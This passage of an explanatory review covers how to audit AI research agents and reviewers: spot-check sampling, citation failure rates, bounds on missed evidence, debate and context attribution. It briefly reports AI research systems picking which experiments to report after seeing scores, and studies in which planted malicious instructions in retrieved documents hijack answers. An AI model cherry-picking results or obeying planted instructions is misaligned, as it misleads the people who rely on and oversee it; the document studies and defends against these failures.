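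Their simplest method audits every item whose confidence is below a threshold, and spot-checks the others with a small fixed probability. Whenever an audit finds an error, the threshold moves by:

change = *η* × (1 − *π* − *α*) / *π*

Here *α* is the share of errors allowed to escape, *π* is the probability that the method would audit that item, and *η* is the step size. If *α* is 10% and the spot-check probability is 5%, an error below the threshold, where *π* is 1, lowers the threshold by 0.1 steps. An error found in a spot check raises it by 17 steps, because about 19 others have probably escaped for each one found this way. Without spot checks, the auditor would never learn about mistakes made with high confidence.

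The share of errors that escape differs from *α* by at most (1/*η* + 1/spot-check probability) divided by the expected number of errors. This bound holds even if the confidence scores are poor or someone manipulates them. But if *η* is also 0.05, guaranteeing a share within two percentage points of the target requires about 2,000 expected errors. The guarantee is therefore useful to an operator who codes reports for years, but not to an officer with 40 reports and one decision to make.

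Gibbs and colleagues tested this method and two refinements on tasks such as spotting unsafe chatbot responses. For that task, GPT-5.4 voted eight times on each response, and the share of "safe" votes was the confidence score. The escape rates were generally close to the target, though two methods slightly exceeded it on one set of chatbot responses. All three methods needed fewer audits than random checking, which has to cover 90% of items to let only 10% of errors through.

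The reduction in checking depends on errors having low confidence scores, and a plausible false report may not receive one. Gibbs and colleagues prove that if errors occur even at the highest confidence score, no method of this kind can do better than random checking in the worst case. They also assume that the auditor is always right.

### How much an AI reviewer checks

An operator may have another model do the checking, and that model must decide how many items to look up. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested how that decision depends on what the reviewer believes about the work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Some briefs contained one wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, and was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours lost. On those terms,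 checking all nine figures saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it nearly always checked everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% and above it checked all nine figures every time. Checking only some of the figures would have been useful, because the reviewer still caught 32% of the errors when Lijo limited it to a single lookup.

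Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and made none in 29 of 40 reviews. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. It was no worse at recognising errors, and corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it.

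Adding a warning to the instructions that claims about past accuracy were unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of briefs still went out with an error. The judges with an incomplete register of replaced standards did respond to a warning, so the difference may lie in the model or the task. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which deleting misleading information restored detection but warning about it did not.

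The experiment tested one model that was following prices in its instructions, so it doesn't show how people would behave. It does suggest that the reviewer should not see an operator's claim about its own accuracy, and that ordinary software should set the number of checks.

Evidence for a low error rate has to come from audits. If *k* randomly chosen items are all correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/*k*. At the prices in this experiment, the operator would need about 67 clean audits before stopping the checks, and about 300 before claiming an error rate below 1%.

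### What citation audits find

Research agents produce reports with dozens of citations, and several teams have checked those citations in bulk. A citation can fail because its source doesn't exist, doesn't support the claim, or is unreliable, and each problem takes a different check to find.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether cited web addresses work. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations from three agents working on open questions in medicine. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models' claims with the pages they cited. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for 761,495 citations from ten models and also rated whether each type of source suited the subject.

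| Audit | Source probably never existed | Source doesn't support the claim | Type of source is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, ten systems | 3% to 13% | not tested | not tested |
| Jeong, three medical agents | 0.7% | 16% or 11%, depending on the judge | not tested |
| Onweller and colleagues, 11 leading models | not tested | 23% to 61% | not tested |
| Seo and colleagues, ten models | not tested | 31% | 27% |

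Missing sources are the easiest failure to find and fix. Rao and colleagues counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of it. This test separates invented addresses from real pages that have since gone offline, which made up about two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent. When three models could use a link-checking tool and revise their answers, confirmed dead links fell below 1%. Auditors also have to avoid mistaking a busy server's refusals for missing records, an error that inflated the number of invented citations more than tenfold in Jeong's first pass.

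Some models still often invent sources. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found fabrication rates from 10% to 98%, and an overall rate of 35% for the five models released in 2026. Jeong's agents could search medical databases, which may explain much of the difference.

An AI can also misdescribe a real source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) found no invented references in its tests of research tools, but did find wrong titles, altered quotations and a referee's comment attributed to the article under review.

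Citations that don't support their claims are now the more common problem, and they can be missed when the link works. One of Jeong's agents made a roughly correct claim about the effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine and cited a real paper for it, but the paper was an eye study that never mentioned a vaccine. Jeong's rates come from AI judges that mostly read only titles and abstracts, and a small check by non-experts flagged fewer citations than the judges did.

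Onweller and colleagues found that a smaller share of agents' claims was supported when the agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures may exaggerate the problem because the audit applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage and counted uncertain cases as failures.

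Exact quotations make it easier to check whether a source supports a claim, because software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source. In a test on clinical claims in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Claude Opus 5 backed 98% of its claims with a quotation that passed this check, and Gemini 3.8 Flash backed all of its own. The older GPT-4.1 mini did so for 34% to 63% of its claims, depending on how far from the claim the audit looked for a quotation. Someone still has to judge whether the quoted words support the claim.

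These failures are common enough for a small sample to find. If each citation has a 16% chance of not supporting its claim, independently of the others, an answer with 10 citations has an 83% chance of at least one failure. Checking five of them would find at least one failure 58% of the time.

A citation to an unreliable source can pass both of the other checks. In Seo and colleagues' data, about 20% of all citations failed only because the type of source was unsuitable, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. The models that chose better sources often represented them less accurately. GPT-5 took 8% of its citations from unsuitable sources but distorted 42% of what it cited, while a Claude Haiku model took 30% from unsuitable sources and distorted 12%. If an auditor tested only one of these qualities, the choice would determine which model ranked higher.

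The type of source is only a rough guide to its accuracy, since a blog can be right and an official page can be out of date. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of research reports, asks its judge to assess separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the available evidence as a whole does. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that covers every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

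## Detecting evidence that was left out

Suppose all 40 retrieved reports are true, genuine and correctly cited. None describes serious harm, but 60 of the 1,960 excluded reports do. The model's conclusion is still misleading because the reports it read don't represent the whole store.

A search that picked 40 of the 2,000 reports at random would have about a 29% chance of missing all of the 60, and a query for "common side effects" makes that more likely. Search software also matches documents by topic rather than by conclusion. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that searching for the claim "treatment X reduces symptom Y" retrieves papers that mention X and Y, whether they support the claim, refute it or study something else.

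### Why the retrieved reports cannot settle it

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that checking only the retrieved documents cannot establish a useful upper limit on how much the search missed. Suppose a procedure judges only the 40 retrieved reports and then states a maximum number of harm reports among the 1,960 excluded ones. Those 40 reports could be identical whether none of the excluded reports describes harm or all of them do, so the procedure would state the same maximum in both cases. To be correct in the second case, that maximum has to be 1,960, which gives the officer no information because it is the total number of excluded reports.

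The result holds even if the procedure has the full text of the excluded reports, as long as nobody has judged whether they describe harm. Better reasoning by the model doesn't change the result, and neither does having more reviewers reread the same 40 reports.

The theorem rules out guarantees that hold regardless of what the excluded reports contain. An officer could instead assume, for example, that harm reports become steadily rarer as search scores fall, and extrapolate from the reports the model read. But the officer can test that assumption only by looking at some excluded reports.

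### How many excluded reports to check

The officer therefore has to sample the excluded pool. The chance of finding left-out evidence there follows the same formula as the chance of finding altered reports among the 40.

| Harm reports among the 1,960 | Chance that 100 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 96% | about 95 |
| 20 | 65% | about 270 |
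| 5 | 23% | about 880 |
| 1 | 5% | 1,862 |

At ten minutes a report, 100 checks take about 17 hours and 880 take about 147. If 100 checks find nothing, the officer can be 95% confident that the pool contains no more than 56 harm reports, which is weak reassurance that a drug is safe.

No cleverer method can do much better. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider any audit that tries to rule out *m* or more relevant items among *N*₀ excluded ones. If there are that many, the audit may wrongly rule them out with a probability of at most *δ*. If there are none, it has to succeed with a probability of at least 1 − *β*. When the pool contains no relevant items, such an audit must check, on average, at least this many:

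(1 − *β* − *δ*) × *N*₀ / *m*

To see why, we can start with an audit that checks *T* reports in a pool containing no harm reports. If we then turn *m* randomly chosen reports into harm reports, the chance that the audit checks any of them is at most *mT*/*N*₀. When *T* is small, the audit will usually find exactly what it found before and wrongly pass the pool. With *β* and *δ* both at 5%, ruling out five harm reports among 1,960 takes at least 353 checks on average. Random sampling takes about 880, so no other method could reduce the number of checks by more than about 60%.

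This bound applies to ruling out harm, not to finding it. A search for "liver" might turn up the missing report in minutes, so the officer should try that first. But if the search finds no such report, the officer has a somewhat larger retrieved set and still no bound on what is missing.

Lawyers already sample discarded documents in this way. In legal discovery, the parties have to produce relevant documents, and software selects the likely ones for people to read. In elusion sampling, reviewers read a random sample of the documents the software did not select and use the number of relevant ones to estimate how many the software missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to derive exact guarantees from such a sample. In their worked example, software excludes 70,000 of 100,000 sentences. If reviewers check 300 of the excluded sentences and find none relevant, they can be 97.5% confident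 that the software missed at most 853. If they find one, the limit rises to 1,287, and if they find two, to 1,668.

A search can miss a large share of the relevant evidence even when an audit puts a low limit on what it missed. If relevant items make up 1% of a collection, and the audit shows that those the search missed make up at most 0.5% of the collection, the search may have missed half of the relevant items. The officer therefore also needs to know how many harm reports the model did read.

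The guarantee depends on three further conditions. The person checking has to recognise a harm report, which requires reading the text, because the liver-failure report's severity code is "minor". The search has to be final before the audit starts. If the officer finds a harm report in the sample and improves the query, they need a fresh sample to test the new search. The sample also has to come from the passages excluded for this particular question. An operator could sample excluded passages across thousands of users' questions to learn how much the system misses in general, but that would not show whether it missed something about this drug.

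### Searches without a boundary

On the open web, the officer has no list of excluded pages to sample from. Even with a list, if a million pages were relevant and five contradicted the answer, the officer would need to check about 450,000 pages for a 95% chance of finding one of the five.

Agents that search the web tend to give one-sided answers. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested research agents on debated questions and found that between 55% and 95% of their answers were one-sided, depending on the agent. These systems are more than a year old, and a one-sided answer can be correct. The test measured only the finished answers, so the slant may have come from the writing rather than the search.

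*Search Shapes Conclusions*, the paper on unrepresentative citations, isolates the effect of the search. The researchers gave a public research agent 36 questions and a fixed set of documents, each scored from −1 (strongly against the claim) to 1 (strongly for it). They ran the agent in pairs of runs that began with the same query, ranking supporting documents first in one run and opposing documents first in the other. By the fourth search, the two runs had issued different queries in 64% of pairs and opened different sequences of documents in 75%. The average score of the first two documents differed by 0.58 between the runs, although both had the same documents available.

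If the agent's software logs how likely it was to open each document, an auditor can partly correct for this. *Search Shapes Conclusions* first has a model predict the score of every document in the pool, then adjusts the average prediction using the documents that the agent opened:

estimate = average prediction + (1/*K*) × sum of [(actual score − predicted score) / (*N* × *p* × *s*)]

*N* is the number of documents in the pool and *K* is the maximum number of rounds. For each opened document, *p* is the probability that the agent would choose it and *s* is the probability that the search would last long enough to reach it. In a pool of 20, a document with a one in two chance of being chosen gets a tenth of the weight of a document with a one in 20 chance. This keeps documents that the agent was likely to open anyway from dominating the result. A final step moves the estimate towards the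 average prediction, because the correction is erratic when the agent has opened few documents.

With the public agent, this method had an average error of 0.23, compared with 0.57 for averaging the scores of the documents read. Most of that improvement came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.24 on their own. On 200 questions from medical reviews, where the predictions were poor, the method reduced the error by only 9%.

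The correction also requires a fixed pool in which every document has some chance of selection. If part of the pool is unreachable, the method can give only a range for the average score. Suppose the reachable documents average 0.5 and 20% of the pool is unreachable. The unreachable documents could all score −1 or all score 1, so the true average lies between 0.2 and 0.6. In this example, once more than a third of the pool is unreachable, the range includes zero and the auditor can't tell which side the evidence favours. On the web, nobody knows what share of the documents is unreachable.

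The practical solution is to limit any claim of completeness to a defined pool of evidence, such as everything that three named databases held on a certain date.

### When silence is bad news

Even if the officer can't sample the missing evidence, its absence may be informative. Economists study this in disclosure games, in which a sender wants a favourable decision and can withhold evidence but not forge it.

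Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that withholding evidence can fail completely. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) summarises the reasoning. Suppose the officer knows that a company has run a trial, with a result between 0 (worst) and 10 (best). A company with a 10 will publish it. Silence then means 9 or lower, so a company with a 9 also publishes, to avoid being mistaken for one with a lower result. This process, called unravelling, continues through 8, 7 and so on until only a company with a 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. The officer can therefore treat silence as the worst possible result.

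Unravelling can stop early if the officer can only say yes or no. In an example adapted from Shishkin and colleagues, a drug's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the officer approves it if its expected quality is at least 0.75. In one stable outcome, companies prove only whether the quality is above 0.5. Drugs above 0.5 have an average quality of 0.75, so the officer approves all of them, including one with a true quality of 0.55. Full disclosure is also a stable outcome and is better for the officer, but it isn't guaranteed.

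Unravelling also fails when the officer doesn't know how much evidence the company has. In a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, which Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, builds on, the sender may have no evidence at all. A company with a bad result can then stay silent and pass for a company that never ran a trial. It does so whenever its result is worse than the average quality that the officer expects from silent companies. Suppose results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the officer thinks there is a 50% chance that the company ran the trial. The threshold *t* then solves

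*t* = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × *t* × *t*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × *t*)

which gives 0.41, so companies hide the worst 41% of results. If the officer is 90% sure that there was a trial, companies still hide the worst 24%. Only certainty brings the threshold down to zero.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies a case in which the sender can never prove that it has disclosed everything. A new hedge fund trades with its own money for a while before it accepts outside investors, who don't know when the trading began. The manager can drop the earliest returns and present the rest as the full record. In equilibrium, some managers leave in a few poor early returns, because a very short record would look even worse. So an officer shouldn't treat some unfavourable evidence as a sign that the record is complete.

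These models fit a company that chooses what to put in the document store better than they fit the AI system that searches it. The AI system never read the 1,960 excluded reports, so its failure to mention them is not evidence of what they contain. The theory does show why an independent count is useful. If the officer knows from a public register that a company started 12 trials, but the store contains only nine, they have good reason to suspect the other three.

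### Imitating honest data

Gao shows that a careful sender can cherry-pick evidence and still pass a statistical check if the officer has no count of the observations. The sender drops just enough of them for the rest to match the pattern the officer would expect if the favourable claim were true. Dropping too many can give the sender away. For example, if 5% of reports about a typical safe drug describe serious harm, a company that submits no such reports looks suspicious.

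Suppose serious harm appears in 5% of reports about a safe drug and 20% of reports about a dangerous one. A company with a dangerous drug holds 1,000 reports, of which 800 are mild and 200 serious. It submits all 800 mild reports but only 42 of the serious ones. All 842 reports are genuine, and about 5% describe serious harm. The submission will pass a test of the proportions, and its figure will be closer to 5% than those of many honest companies with safe drugs, because their figures vary by chance.

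The company can't imitate the size of the full dataset, because it has to withhold at least 158 of its 1,000 reports to make a dangerous drug look safe. An officer who knows there should be 1,000 can tell that some are missing. But if the officer doesn't know, the remaining 842 could be the complete record of a smaller company with a safe drug. In Gao's model, the officer responds by trusting all datasets of that size a little less, which harms honest companies with little data and benefits dishonest ones with a lot.

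More detailed checks make imitation harder. If the officer also compares patients' ages and doses, the company has to match every combination and will usually need to drop more reports to do so. But this only reduces how much data the company can submit, so without some idea of the true total, the officer still can't tell whether reports were left out.

Statistical checks help detect crude or accidental omission, such as a search that returned no serious reports at all. Passing them is poor evidence that nothing was left out if the sender knew which checks to expect.

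### Fixing the plan and searching again

Before the system runs, the officer can write down which databases to search, which queries to use, how many results to read and when to stop. Early findings then can't influence later queries, and any departure from the plan shows up in the retrieval log. A fixed plan would also have restricted the AI research systems that picked which experiments to report after seeing the test scores.

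*Search Shapes Conclusions* gives some indication of which parts of the plan matter most. In 4,800 runs, the researchers compared an agent's choice of documents with random choice, and its choice of when to stop with a fixed limit. When they repeated the runs, the effect of document choice on each question was fairly consistent, scoring about 0.68 where 1 is perfect agreement, but the effect of choosing when to stop was mostly noise, at about 0.10. A rule for which documents to open therefore probably does more to prevent a consistent slant than a rule for when to stop. The researchers didn't test whether fixed plans lead to better answers, and such plans prevent the system from following up unforeseen clues. The officer could require the system to finish the planned searches first and log any extra ones separately.

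A second search helps to the extent that it finds what the first one missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari express the share of relevant items that a series of searches misses as a product:

share missed = (1 − *γ*₁) × (1 − *γ*₂) × …

Here *γ*₁ is the share that the first search finds, and *γ*₂ is the share of the remainder that the second finds. If the first search finds 70% of the harm reports and the second finds half of the rest, together they miss 15%. If the second search uses the same index and similar words, it may find only a tenth of the rest, in which case together they miss 27%. The two searches can return nearly identical lists and both miss the same reports, so agreement between them is weak evidence that nothing was left out.

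To measure *γ*₂, the officer needs a representative sample of harm reports. Those found by the first search aren't representative, because they are the easy ones to find. A random sample of the whole store would work, but it would take many checks to find enough harm reports. The officer could also test the search on reworded copies of known harm reports, for example with "liver failure" changed to "hepatic failure". If the search finds the reworded copies of all 300 reports in a representative sample, the officer can be 95% confident that this kind of rewording would make it miss fewer than 1% of such reports.

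Many systems have a second agent review the first one's work, but the reviewer rarely does its own search. Rasheed and colleagues observe that the reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it confirms that the report is consistent but misses errors made earlier. *Tool-MAD* (2026) describes a more independent way to check facts. One agent retrieves from a document store, the other uses a search engine, and each writes new queries in response to the other's latest answer. A judge model then reads the whole exchange.

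### An agent that looks for contrary evidence

An opposing agent is explicitly told to find evidence against the first agent's answer, because agents often don't look for such evidence unprompted. *DRNOISE* (2026) left research tasks unchanged except for adding a single plausible document that gave a direct but conflicting answer. The agents did not consistently consult and reconcile the underlying records.

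The opposing agent also has to be able to reach the contrary evidence. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) tested a shared memory for debating agents. When the memory kept contradictory items and gave the debate a ranked list of them, the F1 score rose by 0.34, and successful attacks fell from 22 to 7 out of 122 planted items. The researchers first measured only an eighth of that gain because a retrieval limit had put three-quarters of the planted contradictions out of reach, much as the archive tool's limit of 20 hid thousands of documents. They found the problem by logging how many conflicts each search returned. Once the agents could reach the contradictions, two features that relied on trust and provenance lowered accuracy, so hiding the less trusted side of a disagreement may be worse than showing both.

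The best-known evidence on opposing agents comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they could not read. AI advocates could read and quote the full text. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Either a single advocate argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, or two advocates argued for opposite answers.

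| What the judge had | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One advocate with quotations | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposing advocates with quotations | 76% | 88% |

AI judges did little better than guessing when they heard from a single advocate, even though the quotations were verified. The system in the drug review is like that single advocate because it supplies genuine citations for one conclusion. When Khan and colleagues made the advocates more persuasive, judges became less accurate with one advocate and more accurate with two. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier study of the same kind, in which human judges made many of their errors because the single advocate had obscured the relevant evidence.

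Debate worked well here partly because both advocates had the whole story, so no evidence was withheld from them. In a drug review, if neither advocate retrieves a report of liver failure, the judge will hear two confident arguments and not learn about it.

### Later debate experiments

Later studies suggest that much of debate's benefit comes from bringing hidden evidence to the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. This is disappointing for researchers who want debate to improve judges' reasoning, but an officer who can't read 2,000 reports needs help seeing the evidence in them.

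In one set of experiments, a judge model could see a problem and a proposed solution, and a critic either agreed or disagreed with the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. One independent critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, so an operator could get most of the value from a single opposing report.

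Debate has generally made human judges more accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%. A single advocate lowered the accuracy of people who started with mainstream beliefs from 63% to 56%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on claims about little-known technologies. About half of the judges started with a false belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single advocate made no significant difference.

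In the same study, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models already did well without a debate, so they had little room to improve. Even so, the mixed results are a reason to have a person judge the exchange when the decision is important.

### Judges that see both sides and still pick one

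A second search or an opposing agent helps only if the judge takes account of what it finds. Xu tested this in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), using claims from a fact-checking dataset that has a label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The judges received evidence that human annotators had collected, including material for and against each claim. They could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

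On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four recent models chose "supports" or "refutes" between 21% and 48% of the time, even though their instructions described the conflicting label in detail, told them not to reduce such cases to one side, and gave three examples. With neutral instructions that only named the four labels, the rate rose to between 59% and 64%. In one case, the claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. An earlier panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

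The models had often detected the conflict. When Xu asked two of them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence conflicted, they answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, and for fewer than 12% of the claims on which picking a side was correct. More retrieval would not have helped, because the context already contained evidence for both sides. The exact rates are less certain, since nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels.

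These results support asking about conflict separately from the verdict, but letting the answer override the verdict automatically is riskier. In one of Xu's tests, a validator model split each claim into parts and judged the evidence for each. When the validator's result alone decided the verdict, accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 39%. In the drug review, it would probably be better to send the officer the conflict warning and the reports on each side.

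## Changing the inputs to test what a conclusion depends on

Whether the 40 reports conflict or all agree, the safety officer still needs to know which of them the conclusion rests on, and the model's citations are an unreliable guide. If the retrieval log contains the exact text the model read, the officer can change that text, run the model again and see whether the conclusion changes. A report's influence is the difference it makes to the probability of the conclusion:

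influence of report *i* = P("safe" with all 40 reports) − P("safe" with all except report *i*)

Measuring a report's influence takes repeated runs, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the model concludes "safe" in 45 of 50 runs with all 40 reports and in 35 of 50 without report 0731. The estimated influence of that report is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15. Testing every report this way would take 2,050 runs.

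Software with access to the model's word probabilities can avoid most of the repetition by calculating how likely the model was to write the original answer. AttriBoT, a method described in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), scores each item by how far the logarithm of that probability falls when that item is removed.

### Removing, replacing, reversing and reordering

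Removing a report also shortens the context. Replacing it with a neutral one, such as a report on an unrelated drug, can avoid this, but the filler can have effects of its own. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a question-answering system told to answer only from the supplied text. Given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages, it answered 83.7% of questions correctly, about six points more than with the passages its search had found. The runs without passages needed different instructions, which probably explains much of the contrast. Still, an officer who gets different results from removing a report and replacing it should suspect that the filler caused the difference.

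Reversing a report's finding tests whether the model relies on the report. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a fact, such as a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original fact, it had answered from memory. Across six small open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims. The four larger models attached a citation to at least 89% of these remembered claims, although the altered passages no longer supported them. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying the remembered claims.

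The edit has to be complete and believable. In an early version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answering from memory. The size of the change also mattered, with one model giving the date it remembered 4.6% of the time when the new date was 2 to 5 years away and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. To reverse the liver-failure report, the officer would have to change the diagnosis, the blood tests and the severity code together.

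Reordering the documents doesn't change the evidence, so a conclusion that changes with the order depends on something other than the evidence. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) planted malicious instructions in one of ten documents. On a set of factual questions, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 64% to 49% when that document came first and to 12% when it came last. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling from 77% to 49% when the document came first and to 64% when it came last. The officer should therefore try several orders.

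### Two reports that copy each other

Suppose an AI concludes from one clinical trial that a drug is safe, and the trial appears twice in the AI's context. Report A describes the trial, and report B copies report A.

| Reports in the context | Probability of "safe" |
|---|---|
| All 40 | 95% |
| All except A | 95% |
| All except B | 95% |
| All except A and B | 10% |

Removing either report alone changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, but removing both reverses the answer, which gives them a combined influence of 85 points. An officer who tested the reports one at a time would therefore rank the two most important ones last.

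A Shapley value is instead an item's average contribution over every order in which the items could be added. If A comes first, it contributes 85 points and B contributes none. The reverse holds if B comes first, so each report gets 42.5 points. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) works through the same case with two identical AI models and points out that an item can have a positive Shapley value and still be redundant. The credit also shrinks as copies are added, so with ten copies of the trial, each would get only 8.5 points.

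Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long documents such as company reports and slide decks. For about a fifth of the questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared somewhere the benchmark had not marked. The researchers then covered either the marked location or every known copy in questions that models had answered correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94% correctly after losing the marked location, but only 53% after losing every copy. Across four models, covering only the marked location failed to reveal the model's dependence on the fact in 41% to 56% of cases. These tests used only 25 to 32 questions per model, which the researchers selected because the needed fact had copies.

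The officer can't test every possible group of reports, because 40 reports form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Removing all the reports on the same patient, trial or hospital together would be more practical, and the provenance records may show which reports those are. Software can also search for copies. Yuan and colleagues' detector found only about 55% of the pages with copies, but covering what it found had 78% of the effect of covering every copy.

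Even a group test doesn't show which copy the model read, so if the conclusion depends on a trial that three reports describe, the officer should check the trial itself.

### Estimating influence from random removals

Context attribution is the general name for methods that score how much each part of the context contributed to an answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many items at once instead of one at a time. For each rerun, software keeps or drops every item by the toss of a coin and calculates the probability that the model would still write the original answer. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

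log-odds of the answer ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v* is 1 if an item was in the context and 0 if not, and *w* is the item's influence score. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of the answer divided by the probability of getting any other answer. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most scores to zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on a few items, and it keeps the number of reruns low. In one example, 32 reruns were enough to score 98 sentences.

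To check the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed new random sets of items. They ranked these removals by the total score of the items that remained, then compared this predicted ranking with the actual one. With 32 reruns, their method matched or beat the alternatives they tried, including leave-one-out and the model's internal attention weights. Most of these tests used small models from 2024.

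The equation assumes that separate effects add up, and copies break that assumption. If fitted to the example of reports A and B, it would predict an 84% probability of "safe" after removing A alone (the true figure is 95%) and 29% after removing both (the true figure is 10%). Yuan and colleagues saw this problem in practice. When a fact had copies, ContextCite gave the marked passage about a third of the score it gave comparable passages without copies. The scores of all the copies added up to about the normal total, so the officer should add up the scores within each group of related reports. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding back a few reruns to test whether the equation fits.

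The method can also miss a document's influence on statements that follow from earlier ones. If an answer states that someone was born in 1990 and then gives their age, the age may seem to depend on no document, because the method holds the earlier sentence fixed. A reasoning trace contains many such steps. The officer should therefore have the model reason afresh after each removal, since the resampling experiment with medical questions showed that old reasoning can carry a false input's influence even after the input is gone.

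| Method | Altered contexts needed for 40 reports |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 40 |
| Every pair | 780 |
| ContextCite | 32 in the original tests, 128 in those by Yuan and colleagues |
| Exact Shapley values | About 1.1 trillion |
| Trained predictor | None after training |

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for more than a few documents, so later methods approximate them. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) estimates them from samples and concludes that leave-one-out is less accurate but reasonable when compute is limited. *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) trains a separate model to predict each document's influence without reruns. *MaxShapley* (2025) also avoids reruns, by having a model rate how well each source supports each point in the answer. This takes little compute, but it measures whether a source agrees with the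 answer, and a source can also agree with a claim that the model remembered from training.

Removal scores are also poor at detecting remembered claims. In the comparison by Abbas and colleagues, leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best approach compared the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the context, and averaged 0.79. The researchers consider even that too inaccurate to act on.

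### Using influence to choose what to audit

An influence score can't show that a report is false, because a genuine report and a forgery with the same wording would get the same score. A high score is a reason to check the report against an outside source, and the officer can use the scores as weights in a sampling audit.

There is some evidence that ranking inputs by influence directs attention to the right ones. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential item in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the attack. But an instruction that takes over the answer is easy to find this way, whereas a false report that agrees with ten true ones might have almost no influence of its own.

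A low score therefore doesn't rule out a report's influence on the conclusion, and the tests cover only reports that reached the model. If a separate search finds the missing liver-failure report, the officer can add it to the context and rerun the review. The omission mattered if the answer changes, but if the model still concludes that the drug is safe, better retrieval would not have been enough to change its conclusion.

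### Answering from each document separately

A designer can limit a corrupt document's influence in advance instead of measuring it afterwards. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. A corrupt document can then change only one of the answers being combined.

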